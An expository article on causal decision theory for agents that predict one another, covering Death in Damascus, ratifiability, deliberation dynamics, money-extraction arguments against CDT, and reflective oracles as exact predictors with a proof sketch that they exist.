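# Causal decision theory built on predictors: how mutually predicting agents play games

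## Causal choice among players who predict one another

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Decision Theory*, Paul Weirich calls it the prevailing form of decision theory among those who distinguish it from evidential decision theory. The rule is hard to apply in a game because the effects of an agent's action depend on what other agents do, and those agents may be trying to predict what this one will do.

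The literature on this problem mostly treats the players as computer programs with access to a predictor, a procedure that estimates the output of a computation that may itself consult the predictor. A game is transparent when every player has a model of how the others decide. How causal players act in a transparent game depends on what kind of predictor they have, and it is not obvious that a suitable one can exist.

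### Expected utility and the causal counterfactual

An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Weirich gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He mistakenly holds the probability of passing fixed when he compares the two actions, even though studying raises it. The probabilities have to depend on the action, and decision theorists disagree about what kind of dependence should count.

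Ordinary conditional probability measures evidence, which can differ from causal influence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, although the first toss does not affect the second. Actions can be evidence in the same way. Suppose a disease and a pleasant habit have a common cause, so that people with the habit more often have the disease, although the habit does not cause it. An agent who follows evidential decision theory, which uses conditional probabilities, may give up the habit because it is evidence of the disease. An agent who follows CDT keeps the habit, since giving it up would not prevent the disease.

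Several formulas capture the causal rule. The philosopher David Lewis wrote it in 1981 as

EU(A) = Σ P(K) · U(K and A),

where A is an action and each K is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The sum runs over all such hypotheses. P(K) is the same whichever action the agent is evaluating, so an action earns no credit for being a sign of a favourable K.

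The same idea can be written as a causal counterfactual, a function that takes an action, holds fixed everything the action does not cause, and returns the resulting utility. The Alignment Forum article *Causal decision theories* describes evaluating it by imagining the universe as it will be at the moment of acting, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forward. Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, presents the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel's more exact version. A fact belongs to Sobel's counterfactual scenario if it already holds and would still hold if the agent did the act, or if it does not yet hold and the act would bring it about. When players move simultaneously, the other players' choices are among the facts that would still hold.

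Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, put this into computational terms. Let W be a program that simulates the agent's whole environment, including A, the program that makes the agent's decisions. In their example W runs A and returns $20 if A outputs 0, and $15 otherwise. Running W reveals the outcome of only one action, the one that A in fact outputs. The agent also needs to know how it would have fared with the other. So the counterfactual, call it C, takes the action as an input in place of the call to A:

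C(0) = $20 and C(1) = $15.

C must agree with W about the action the agent really takes, so W() = C(A()). CDT then requires A to output the action a that maximizes the expected utility of C(a), here action 0. If two actions tie, the agent may choose either or randomize between them. For a robot, computing C would mean simulating the robot's surroundings with the output signal of its decision-making component replaced by a 0 or a 1. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has C and do not explain how to extract it from W, so their theory takes causal relationships as given.

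The definition stays the same when the environment contains other agents. For player 1 in a two-player game, the counterfactual C₁(a) is the outcome when player 1's action is a and player 2's program runs unchanged.

### Games and equilibria

*Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines a normal-form game as a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. Its example of pure competition is Matching Pennies, in which two players each show one side of a penny. Player 1 takes both coins if the sides match, and player 2 takes both if they differ. In each cell of the payoff table, player 1's utility comes first.

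| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Let q be the probability that player 2 shows heads. Player 1's choice has no influence on player 2's, so a causal player 1 uses the same q to evaluate both actions. Heads has expected utility q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, and tails has 1 − 2q. The only difficult part for player 1 is finding q. Once it has q, it should show heads if q is above one half and tails if q is below, and at exactly one half the two are equally good.

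A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. A best response does at least as well against the other players' strategies as any alternative. When a best response mixes two actions, the player must be indifferent between them, because otherwise it would gain by dropping the worse one. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies. In its only equilibrium, both players show heads with probability one half, because each is willing to mix only if the other shows heads with that probability.

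Shoham and Leyton-Brown offer an interpretation of mixed strategies that avoids the odd idea of rational players choosing at random. In their interpretation, each player's choice is deterministic, and its mixed strategy is the other players' assessment of how likely it is to take each action. This suits programs rather well, because a program may compute a fixed answer that the other players lack the means to work out.

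In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its own strategy alone. Such equilibria suit players whose calculations are slightly off, but the word "approximate" promises less than it seems to. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe a game in which player 1 chooses up or down and player 2 chooses left or right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
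| Up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 1 + ε/2, 1 | 500, 500 |

The only Nash equilibrium is down and right, where both players get 500. Up and left, where both get 1, is also an ε-equilibrium, because player 1 would gain only ε/2 by moving down and player 2 would lose by moving right. The definition limits only what one player could gain on its own, so an ε-equilibrium can be far from an exact equilibrium in both strategies and payoffs.

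A causal player needs to know the strategies it is best responding to, but neither definition explains how it learns them.

### Why prediction becomes circular

Suppose that two deterministic programs with unlimited computing power play Matching Pennies, and that each has the other's source code. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result of computability theory, guarantees that one can write two such programs. Suppose also that each program correctly forecasts the other's choice. Fallenstein and colleagues derive a contradiction. If player 1 shows heads, player 2 foresees it and shows tails. But player 1 foresees that too and shows tails, contrary to the assumption. Starting from tails also leads to a contradiction, because every outcome has a loser, and a loser with a correct forecast would have shown the other side.

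That argument holds however the players make their forecasts. The most natural method, running the other program to see what it outputs, also fails for the simpler reason that neither program ever reaches a decision. Player 1 runs player 2's code, which runs player 1's code, and so on without end.

The two failures are independent. In another of Shoham and Leyton-Brown's games, two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules and do well only if they choose the same side. The drivers can forecast each other correctly and consistently if both keep left or both keep right. Yet if each driver's program simulates the other's, the programs still run forever. A predictor that avoided the endless simulation would have to settle on one of the two consistent answers, and the payoffs favour neither.

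The economist Ken Binmore had described the problem decades earlier, in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). He imagined that the players are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, and that before play they exchange their Gödel numbers, which encode their complete designs. A perfectly rational machine ought then to be able to predict its opponents, and a universal Turing machine can do so because it can run any other machine from its description. But in the passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, Binmore writes that it cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". He concluded that perfect rationality is in this sense an unattainable ideal. The second part of the work (Binmore 1988) examines what modelling rational players as computing machines involves.

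Giving both players a halting oracle does not let them predict each other in general. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports, for any ordinary program, whether the program ever stops. No ordinary program can do this in general, and a machine with a halting oracle can predict what any ordinary Turing machine will do. But when both players have the oracle, each must predict a program that calls it, and the oracle gives no general answer about such programs. A stronger oracle that covered them would only move the problem up one level, because the players would then be programs that use the stronger oracle.

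This stems from a version of the liar paradox. If a procedure could always give the output of any program, including programs that use the procedure, one could write a program that looks up its own output and returns the opposite. The same paradox arises between two programs in Matching Pennies, where player 1 plays what it predicts player 2 will play, and player 2 plays the opposite of what it predicts player 1 will play.

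The circularity is just as hard to avoid when players start out uncertain about each other and learn as they play. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) studies infinitely long games in which each player must hold beliefs about its opponents' strategies, which presumably depend on how the opponents reason about that player. The grain of truth problem is to find beliefs for all the players at once such that each player assigns some probability to the strategies the others will find optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses the same requirement for agents whose models of the world must include worlds containing agents like themselves.

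### What a predictor must do

To break the circularity of mutual prediction, a predictor must predict the behavior of programs that consult it without fully simulating them. Its forecasts must also still be right, or nearly right, after the players have read and acted on them.

In Matching Pennies, only a probabilistic forecast can pass this test. If the predictor forecasts that player 2 will show heads with probability 0.7, player 1 will show heads. A correct forecast for player 1 is then heads with probability 1, so player 2 will show tails, and the forecast of 0.7 was wrong. Any starting probability other than one half fails in the same way. If the forecast is one half for each player, both are indifferent between heads and tails, and neither has a reason to depart from the forecast.

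Indifference alone does not guarantee a correct forecast, because a player that breaks every tie in favour of heads also follows CDT and would make the forecast of one half false. Indifferent players must also randomise at exactly the rate that the predictor announced. Classical game theory deals with this by letting players choose mixed strategies directly, but Fallenstein and colleagues complain that this treats players as special objects which the description of a game must list one by one. They want a predictor that can handle an environment with players in it without being told which parts are the players, since in the physical world a player is as much a part of the environment as a rock or a cloud.

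The other option is to stop requiring exact predictions. A predictor with limited computing power will make mistakes, so we can require only that its error be as small as its resources allow.

It also matters what the predictor is supposed to forecast. There are three candidates, and they are easy to run together.

- **The agent's own action.** The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that a deliberating agent can have such a forecast: in his view deliberation crowds out prediction. James Joyce replied that an agent may assign probabilities to its own acts but that CDT does not require it to, and the formula above bears him out, since it contains no probability of A. Weirich adds a practical difficulty. One usually measures a person's probabilities by the bets that the person will accept, and a bet on one's own future act may change how one acts.
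- **The other players' actions.** This is the q of Matching Pennies. Together with the payoffs it is all that a causal player needs in that game. In larger games it becomes unwieldy, since ten opponents with two actions each have 1,024 possible combinations of actions between them, and the agent must first know who its opponents are.
- **The utility of each available action.** Here the predictor estimates the output of the causal counterfactual directly, one number for each action, and the agent picks the action with the highest number. The other players' decisions are still there, inside the computation that the predictor is estimating, but the agent never has to forecast them separately.

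The example with the $20 and the $15 shows how the three kinds of forecast differ. A forecast of the agent's own action is "0". There are no other players to forecast. The forecast utilities, with money standing in for utility, are 20 and 15, and the 15 is for an action the agent will not take. Vanessa Kosoy's *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* (2015) uses forecasts of utilities. Each player runs a predictor of a function that evaluates the other players and returns the utility of a selected action. Since every player does this at the same time, each predictor is estimating a computation that includes the other predictors, and the circularity returns in a form that one can state precisely.

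Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano solve the problem of mutual prediction exactly for players with unlimited computing power. They use reflective oracles, which may answer at random in borderline cases. Kosoy solves it approximately for players with limited computing power, using optimal predictor systems, whose forecasts are about as accurate as their resources permit.

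## What a causal agent does with a forecast of its own choice

A forecast of the agent's own act can change what CDT recommends, even though Lewis's formula for causal expected utility contains no probability for that act. The formula weights each dependency hypothesis K by its probability, and the agent's act is sometimes evidence about which K is true. When it is, an agent that learns what it is about to do revises those weights. It then uses the same revised weights for every act it compares, as CDT requires.

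### Death in Damascus

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought the standard example into decision theory. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book that lists the city where each person will be, written in advance from very reliable predictions. The man can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo. He dies if he is in the city listed for him and survives if he is in the other, and nothing he does now can change the book.

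Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the trip to Aleppo cost 0.1. Let p be the probability that the man assigns to his going to Aleppo. He trusts the book, so he also assigns probability p to Death's being in Aleppo. His chance of surviving is then 1 − p in Aleppo and p in Damascus, which gives

EU(Aleppo) = 0.9 − p and EU(Damascus) = p.

If he is sure that he will stay, p is 0. Aleppo is then worth 0.9 and Damascus 0, so by CDT he should leave. Once he is sure that he will leave, p is 1. Aleppo is then worth −0.1 and Damascus 1, so by CDT he should stay. The two cities are worth the same only at p = 0.45. He does better to leave when p is lower and to stay when it is higher.

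Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, takes a case with the same structure from the philosopher Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like them dead, but he does not want to die. Pressing is worth 10 if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance he is one, so pressing has a causal expected utility of 0.99 · 10 − 0.01 · 100 = 8.9. But he also believes that 90% of those who would press the button are psychopaths. Once he is certain he will press, the expected utility drops to 0.1 · 10 − 0.9 · 100 = −89, and he regrets his decision before he has carried it out. Arntzenius thinks a rational person should not be able to foresee such regret, and he counts the case as a real problem for CDT.

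### Ratifiable choices

A choice is ratifiable if it still has the best expected effects once the agent takes that choice into account. To test an act, the agent supposes that it is certain to perform the act, revises its beliefs about the world accordingly, and computes the causal expected utility of every option with the revised beliefs. The act is ratifiable if no other option has a higher expected utility.

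Richard Jeffrey, the founder of evidential decision theory, proposed the test in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. He wanted evidential theory to agree with the causal verdict in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a second box holding $1,000. Taking both boxes is ratifiable, since an agent certain of doing so still gains $1,000 by taking the second box. Taking only the closed box is not ratifiable, because an agent certain of leaving the $1,000 would do better to take it. Harper later applied the test within causal decision theory and to games.

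In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable, so an agent that must choose only ratifiable acts has no permissible choice unless it may also randomize between them. Going to Aleppo with probability 0.45 is ratifiable, because a man who expects to act that way has no reason to prefer either city.

Mixed Nash equilibria are ratifiable for the same reason. A player who takes its own mixed strategy into account finds that no action would do better against what it expects the others to do. Fallenstein and colleagues cite a 1998 chapter by Joyce and Gibbard that gives this causal justification for mixed equilibria. Their own condition on reflective oracles is formally similar to ratifiability, since the oracle's answer about which action is better must be correct when the agent acts on it.

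### Deliberation as repeated adjustment

Ratifiability is a test of a finished decision, but it doesn't give an agent a way to reach one. Brian Skyrms supplied a procedure in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). The agent starts with a forecast of its own act and works out what that forecast implies about the world. It then computes the causal expected utility of each act and shifts only some of the probability towards the acts that look better. The new forecast is further evidence about the world, so the agent repeats the calculation until the forecast stops changing.

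One of Skyrms's update rules adapts a function that John Nash used to prove that equilibria exist. First average the expected utilities of the acts, weighting each by its current probability. An act's gain is the amount by which its expected utility exceeds this average, or zero if it falls short. Then

new P(A) = (P(A) + gain of A) / (1 + sum of all gains).

Suppose the man in Damascus begins with a probability of 0.2 of going to Aleppo. Aleppo is worth 0.7 and Damascus 0.2, so the weighted average is 0.2 · 0.7 + 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.3. Aleppo's gain over this average is 0.4, and Damascus has none. The new probability of going is (0.2 + 0.4) / 1.4, or about 0.429. The table continues the calculation.

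| Round | P(Aleppo) | EU(Aleppo) | EU(Damascus) | Gain of Aleppo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.471 | 0.429 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.442 | 0.458 | 0.442 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.447 | 0.453 | 0.447 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.449 | 0.451 | 0.449 | 0.001 |

A man who begins certain that he will stay overshoots to 0.474 in the first round and then comes down towards 0.45 from above.

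Arntzenius builds his deliberational decision theory on Skyrms's work. He allows any rule for updating the forecast that raises the probability only of acts that are better than the current average, and that raises the total probability of all such acts. He then shows that a resting point always exists if there are finitely many acts and situations and the rule is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast changes the updated forecast only slightly. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a suitable space to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The proof would fail for a predictor who pays an agent only if it ends its deliberation uncertain, because the payment would jump as the forecast reached 0 or 1. Arntzenius answers that the laws of physics are plausibly continuous, and that no physical system obeying continuous laws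 could be such a predictor.

Johnny comes to rest when his chance of being a psychopath makes pressing worth exactly 0. That chance is 1/11, and given his other beliefs it corresponds to a probability of pressing of 10/99, about 0.10. (Arntzenius prints 9/110 and 10/110, figures at which pressing would still be slightly the better act.)

### When every player deliberates

In a game, each player can treat the others as it would treat any uncertain part of its surroundings. It forecasts everyone's actions, adjusts the forecast of its own action, and adjusts its forecasts of the others to match. That alone does not produce a Nash equilibrium, because the players may come to rest on forecasts that do not fit together. Arntzenius, citing Skyrms, lists assumptions under which the resting points of joint deliberation are exactly the Nash equilibria:

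- All players start with the same probabilities for the actions of every player, themselves included.
- These probabilities treat the players' actions as independent of one another.
- Every player deliberates in the way just described, and each knows the others' update rules.
- Each player updates its forecast of another player by applying that player's own rule.

These are strong assumptions, as he says, but they settle some questions that the payoffs leave open. The two drivers, for example, do well only if they choose the same side, so suppose a match is worth 1 and a mismatch 0. If both start by expecting each driver to keep left with probability 0.6, the rule above raises that probability to 0.630, then 0.662, and on towards 1. The shared starting point determines which equilibrium they reach. If it were exactly 0.5, the probability would not change, and the drivers would stay in the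 poor equilibrium in which each picks a side at random.

The result identifies the resting points but does not guarantee that deliberation reaches them. In Matching Pennies, the forecasts circle the equilibrium and drift outwards. If both players start with the forecast that player 1 shows heads with probability 0.6 and player 2 with probability 0.5, then after four rounds of the same rule the forecast for player 2 is back at 0.5, but the forecast for player 1 is 0.318, nearly twice as far from one half as at the start.

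The independence assumption also matters. Death in Damascus violates it because the man's forecast for Death copies his forecast for himself. Suppose Death were instead an ordinary player who scores 1 for meeting the man and 0 for missing him. The man would be indifferent only if Death went to Aleppo with probability 0.45, and Death would be indifferent only if the man went there with probability 0.5. In the Nash equilibrium, the man therefore goes to Aleppo with probability 0.5, whereas his solitary deliberation settled at 0.45. A causal agent can thus reach different forecasts of itself depending on whether it faces a predictor who mirrors it or an opponent who best-responds to it.

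### What to do at the resting point

At p = 0.45 the man is indifferent between the two cities, but he still has to be in one of them tomorrow. Although Arntzenius and Joyce agree about how he should deliberate, they disagree about what he has left to decide afterwards.

Arntzenius treats the resting forecast as the decision. He tentatively holds that making a mixed decision is just ending a rational deliberation with certain probabilities for one's acts. Decision theory then applies to those probabilities and not to the act that follows. Arntzenius admits that this is odd, but he prefers it to the more natural reading, in which the man hands the choice to a chance device set to 0.45, because people rarely have such a device. If the man did have one, he would face a different problem, with a separate option for every possible setting. Arntzenius also regards the step-by-step process as an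 aid that an ideally rational agent does not need. Such an agent is simply at a resting point at all times, and if there are several, at one with the highest utility.

Joyce still treats decision theory as a theory of acts. In *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012), he argues that an agent should deliberate until its beliefs are stable and evaluate its acts with those beliefs, rather than act on its first calculation while deliberation can still yield relevant evidence. In the Damascus case, both acts are then equally good, so the man may pick either. If he sets out for Aleppo, he will come to think that Death is probably there and wish that he had stayed. Joyce holds that this regret does not make the choice irrational, because the man chose on all the evidence he had.

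In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) tentatively sides with Joyce. He argues that in many of the problem cases, appealing to mixed decisions relies on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, while Joyce's proposal yields a similar process of deliberation.

Both proposals are incomplete for agents that predict one another, because neither ensures that an agent's choices match its forecast of them. Joyce allows the man to pick Damascus every time he is indifferent, but if the man knows he has this habit, 0.45 is no longer a reasonable probability for him to assign to going to Aleppo. A player in Matching Pennies who breaks every tie in favour of heads has the same problem. Arntzenius requires the man to assign that probability, but does not explain what would make him go to Aleppo 45% of the time.

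### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

Everything so far has assumed that the man can have a value of p. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn denied this. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of their thesis. According to the weak thesis, an agent choosing among options does not give any of them probability 0 or 1, and according to the strong thesis, it does not give them any probabilities. The weak thesis leaves Skyrms's procedure largely intact, since the man's forecast never has to reach 0 or 1. Under the strong thesis, the procedure could not start, because the man would have no initial forecast to revise.

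Both philosophers argue from betting, taking an agent's probability for an event to be its betting rate, the ratio of price to prize at which it would take either side of a bet. Spohn observed that an agent's willingness to bet on its own act depends on the net gain, not on this ratio. Suppose act A is worth 10 to the agent and act B is worth 12. A bet on A that costs 90 and pays 93 has a net gain of 3, which raises the value of A to 13, so the agent should take the bet and do A. A bet that costs 1 and pays 2 has a net gain of only 1, too little to make A better than B, so the agent should refuse it. Taking the first bet implies a probability for A of at least about 0.97, while refusing the second implies a probability of at most 0.5. No single betting rate fits both responses, so on this account the agent has no probability for A.

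Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reaches the strong thesis with a different argument. Suppose an agent strictly prefers a to b and is offered a bet on a. It now has four options, since it can take or refuse the bet with either act. At any price below the prize, doing a with the bet is better than doing a without it, so the fair betting rate is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent is certain that it will do a. It therefore no longer regards b as something it might do, and by the weak thesis b is not among its options. The argument works for any set of options, so the acts open to the agent would always be exactly those its decision rule permits, and the rule would never exclude anything. Levi rejects this result because a theory of choice should sometimes rule out an available option, though he does not call it incoherent.

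Rabinowicz objects to this treatment of the bet because an agent may be willing to take a bet on a together with doing a, yet be wary of the bet on its own if it has any doubt that it will do a. Levi replies that the agent can have no such doubt, because taking the bet and doing a is, by hypothesis, one option that it can simply carry out. He does not object to an agent predicting itself when it considers the bet on its own, because it is then no longer deliberating about a. Rabinowicz also raises a difficulty that does not depend on bets. The day before the choice, the agent may have good evidence about what it will do. The strong thesis requires it to drop the resulting probability when it starts to deliberate, even though it still has the evidence. He suggests that the thesis is more plausible if it concerns only the part of the mind that makes choices, while the part that forms beliefs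 keeps its forecast.

Joyce shares Weirich's worry that betting on one's own act may change the act, so he denies that bets measure an agent's beliefs about what it will do. He also explains how an agent can predict its own acts and still be free. While it deliberates, its beliefs about what it will do need not match its past record, because coming to believe that it will do something helps bring that act about.

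Hájek (2016) makes the broadest attack on the thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He sorts the arguments for it by theme (agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory), rebuts many of them, and then proposes theoretical roles for probabilities of one's own options. Vavova, commenting on his case, reports that he also says the thesis conflicts with mainstream commitments in epistemology and decision theory.

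Spohn and Levi also have an argument that doesn't depend on the betting argument. Levi writes that even if an agent can have probabilities for its options, they are "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". Death in Damascus is a fairly direct counterexample. The man's forecast of himself is his best evidence about where Death will be, and he needs an opinion about that to evaluate either city. Skyrms's update rule also uses the forecast to weight the average, which is closer to what Levi forbids, because the probabilities of acts then help determine an expected value. One could drop that step, solve directly for the p at which the two cities are equally good, and still get 0.45.

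The issue matters more for game theory than for a single agent's deliberation. Common knowledge of rationality implies that each player knows that it will itself choose rationally, which can conflict even with the weak thesis. Rabinowicz thinks a weaker assumption is enough for one-shot games, namely that each player believes that the others are rational, that they believe this of everyone else, and so on. He says he does not know whether the results that use common priors, which are shared initial probabilities for all combinations of actions, would hold under a weaker assumption. The first assumption behind the Nash result for joint deliberation is a common prior.

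### Extracting money from causal agents

Even an agent that forecasts itself well can lose money by following CDT. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time. Any box he buys therefore has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so he loses 25 cents on average if he buys one.

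A causal buyer nevertheless buys. Whatever the seller predicted, she filled at least one box, so the buyer's probabilities that box 1 is full and that box 2 is full add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 0.5. His purchase cannot change what is inside, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 · $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, which is better than buying nothing.

The natural defence is that the buyer should take account of what he expects himself to do. Let q be his probability of buying box 1 and 1 − q his probability of buying box 2, and suppose that when the seller errs she names the other box. Box 1 is then full with probability 0.25q + 0.75(1 − q), so in dollars

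EU(box 1) = 1.25 − 1.5q and EU(box 2) = 1.5q − 0.25.

A buyer certain of taking box 1 values it at −$0.25 and box 2 at $1.25, so he switches to box 2. If he is certain of taking box 2, he switches to box 1 for the same reason. None of the three pure options is ratifiable. His forecast settles at a probability of one half for each box, where each seems worth $0.50. If he then chooses at random in a way the seller cannot predict, he makes $0.50 on average, and the seller was wrong to think she was 75% accurate.

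The defence thus works only if the seller can predict the buyer no better than he can predict himself. If she can still predict him, a forecast of one half leaves him believing that each box is worth $0.50, although he knows that whichever he takes will probably be empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the seller needs only a small advantage. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can put slightly more than $2 in the box instead of $3 and still profit. People are often that predictable. By October 2020, one rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against human opponents. A buyer that is a deterministic computer program does even worse if the seller has its source code.

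Access to a coin does not fully protect the buyer either. CDT does not require him to toss it, even when he is indifferent. Suppose also that the seller can see whether he randomizes, and empties both boxes if he does. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss of about $1, so a causal buyer would not toss it and would face the original offer again.

In an extended version the loss is certain. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy some box on Tuesday, and on Monday he expects that purchase to lose him $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers. On Monday the buyer relies on a forecast of his own later choice, which most defenders of the thesis that deliberation excludes prediction don't object to.

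Oesterheld and Conitzer call the original offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT and consider several repairs. A buyer who follows on Tuesday the plan he would have committed to on Monday avoids paying the 20 cents, but he still loses on average when he faces the single offer with no Monday stage before it. Another repair drops the assumption that the buyer assigns one definite probability to the contents of each box. Instead, he considers several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judges each purchase by the distribution least favourable to it. He then buys neither box, and he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

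## Exact predictors: reflective oracles and Nash equilibrium

In Matching Pennies, a forecast that each player will choose heads with probability one half leaves both indifferent between heads and tails. The forecast is correct only if both actually choose heads with that probability. Fallenstein and colleagues ensure that they do by using a reflective oracle, a device that answers every question about what an agent will do. When an agent queries the oracle to make its own decision, the answer is the agent's action. Like a halting oracle, a reflective oracle is imaginary, but it also answers questions about programs that call it.

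The idea began in logic. In *Topological truth predicates*, Fallenstein (2014) used a special truth predicate to model agents that predict one another, and Christiano suggested in a comment that a version with computer programs would be easier to follow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein and Taylor worked, announced the finished theory in *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*.

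### What the oracle answers

The programs in the theory are probabilistic oracle machines. These are ordinary programs with two extra instructions. They can flip a coin that has any rational probability of landing heads, and they can call the oracle, O. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a machine that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1, and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. It asks, roughly, whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it is reflective if two conditions hold for every query:

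- if P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) is always 1;
- if P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) is always 0.

P(M = 1) is the probability that M returns 1 when M's own calls go to this oracle. If that probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 0, answer 1, or randomize between them with any probability. Every call uses fresh randomness, even when a machine repeats a query, so the probability of answering 1 to each query completely describes an oracle.

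A program can use these yes-or-no answers to find P(M = 1) to any precision. Suppose the probability is 0.3. The oracle answers 0 at a threshold of 0.5, 1 at 0.25 and 0 at 0.375, so three calls place the value between 0.25 and 0.375, and each further call halves the interval. If a threshold equals the value, the answer may be random, but either answer leaves the value at one end of the remaining interval. Wyeth and colleagues, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that this search needs only the description of M and never runs M. This avoids the endless simulation that would result if each player ran the other's code.

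The definition can also cover machines that may run forever. Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 at thresholds below 0.3 and 0 at thresholds above 0.5. Wyeth and colleagues and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) also require a single cut-off between the two, with the answer 1 below it and 0 above it. In effect, this cut-off splits the 0.2 probability of never stopping between the two outputs. Taylor, writing as jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, recalls an earlier version that answered 0 about any machine that fails to halt with some oracle. The agents in this section always halt, so the choice does not affect them.

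### The liar machine

Kleene's theorem allows a program to contain its own source code, so a program can ask the oracle about itself and then do the opposite:

M = 1 − O(M, 0.5).

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. M then returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 0.5, M would return 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1 and x would be 1, a contradiction. If x were above 0.5, M would return 1 less than half the time and x would have to be 0, again a contradiction. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer 1 with probability 0.5, which is consistent because M then returns 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle may randomize.

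Other programs can still learn M's output probabilities from the oracle, despite the random answer. O(M, 0.49) is always 1 and O(M, 0.51) is always 0, which shows that M behaves like a fair coin. M cannot make this prediction false, because doing the opposite of the oracle's answer is what makes M behave this way.

With a threshold of 0.8, the machine 1 − O(M, 0.8) forces the oracle to answer 1 with probability 0.2, and the machine then returns 1 with probability 0.8. So the oracle can't always toss a fair coin when a machine's probability of returning 1 equals the threshold, because how it has to randomize depends on the machines that consult it.

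### Why a consistent oracle exists

A reflective oracle must be right about infinitely many machines at once, many of which query it about one another. This is harder than being right about a single machine that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists, using a fixed-point argument like the one that proves Nash equilibria exist.

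They describe a candidate oracle by two functions. The number query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p). The number eval(M) is a guess at the probability that M returns 1. Nothing yet makes the two functions agree. A correspondence, which is a function whose values are sets, takes any such pair and returns all the pairs (query′, eval′) that count as corrections of it:

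- query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p, 0 if eval(M) < p, and any number from 0 to 1 if eval(M) = p.
- eval′(M) depends on M's first step of computation. If the step leads to a state N, and one treats N as a machine in its own right, then eval′(M) = eval(N). If M flips a coin, eval′(M) is the average of eval over the two resulting states, weighted by the coin's probabilities. If M calls the oracle, it is the same kind of average, with weights taken from query. If M halts, eval′(M) is the output.

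A fixed point is a pair that is a correction of itself. At a fixed point, eval follows each machine's computation step by step. By induction on the number of steps, eval(M) is at least the probability that M has returned 1 by any given time, and at most the probability that it has not yet returned 0. If M halts with probability 1, both bounds converge to P(M = 1), and the rule for query′ is then exactly the condition that the oracle is reflective. For the liar machine, the fixed point must satisfy eval = 1 − query, and both values are one half.

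A fixed point exists by Kakutani's theorem, which applies to a correspondence from a compact convex space to itself if the set of corrections is always non-empty and convex and the correspondence has a closed graph. A closed graph means that if a sequence of pairs converges and a sequence of corrections of those pairs also converges, the limit of the corrections is a correction of the limit pair. The proof needs the infinite-dimensional version of the theorem because there are infinitely many machines.

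The equations for eval′ pass this test because they contain only sums and products, which are continuous. For query′, if the limit of eval(M) is greater than p, then eval(M) is greater than p from some point in the sequence onwards. The corrected answers are all 1 from that point, so their limit is 1, as required. The same argument gives a limit of 0 when the limit of eval(M) is less than p, and any limit is allowed when it equals p.

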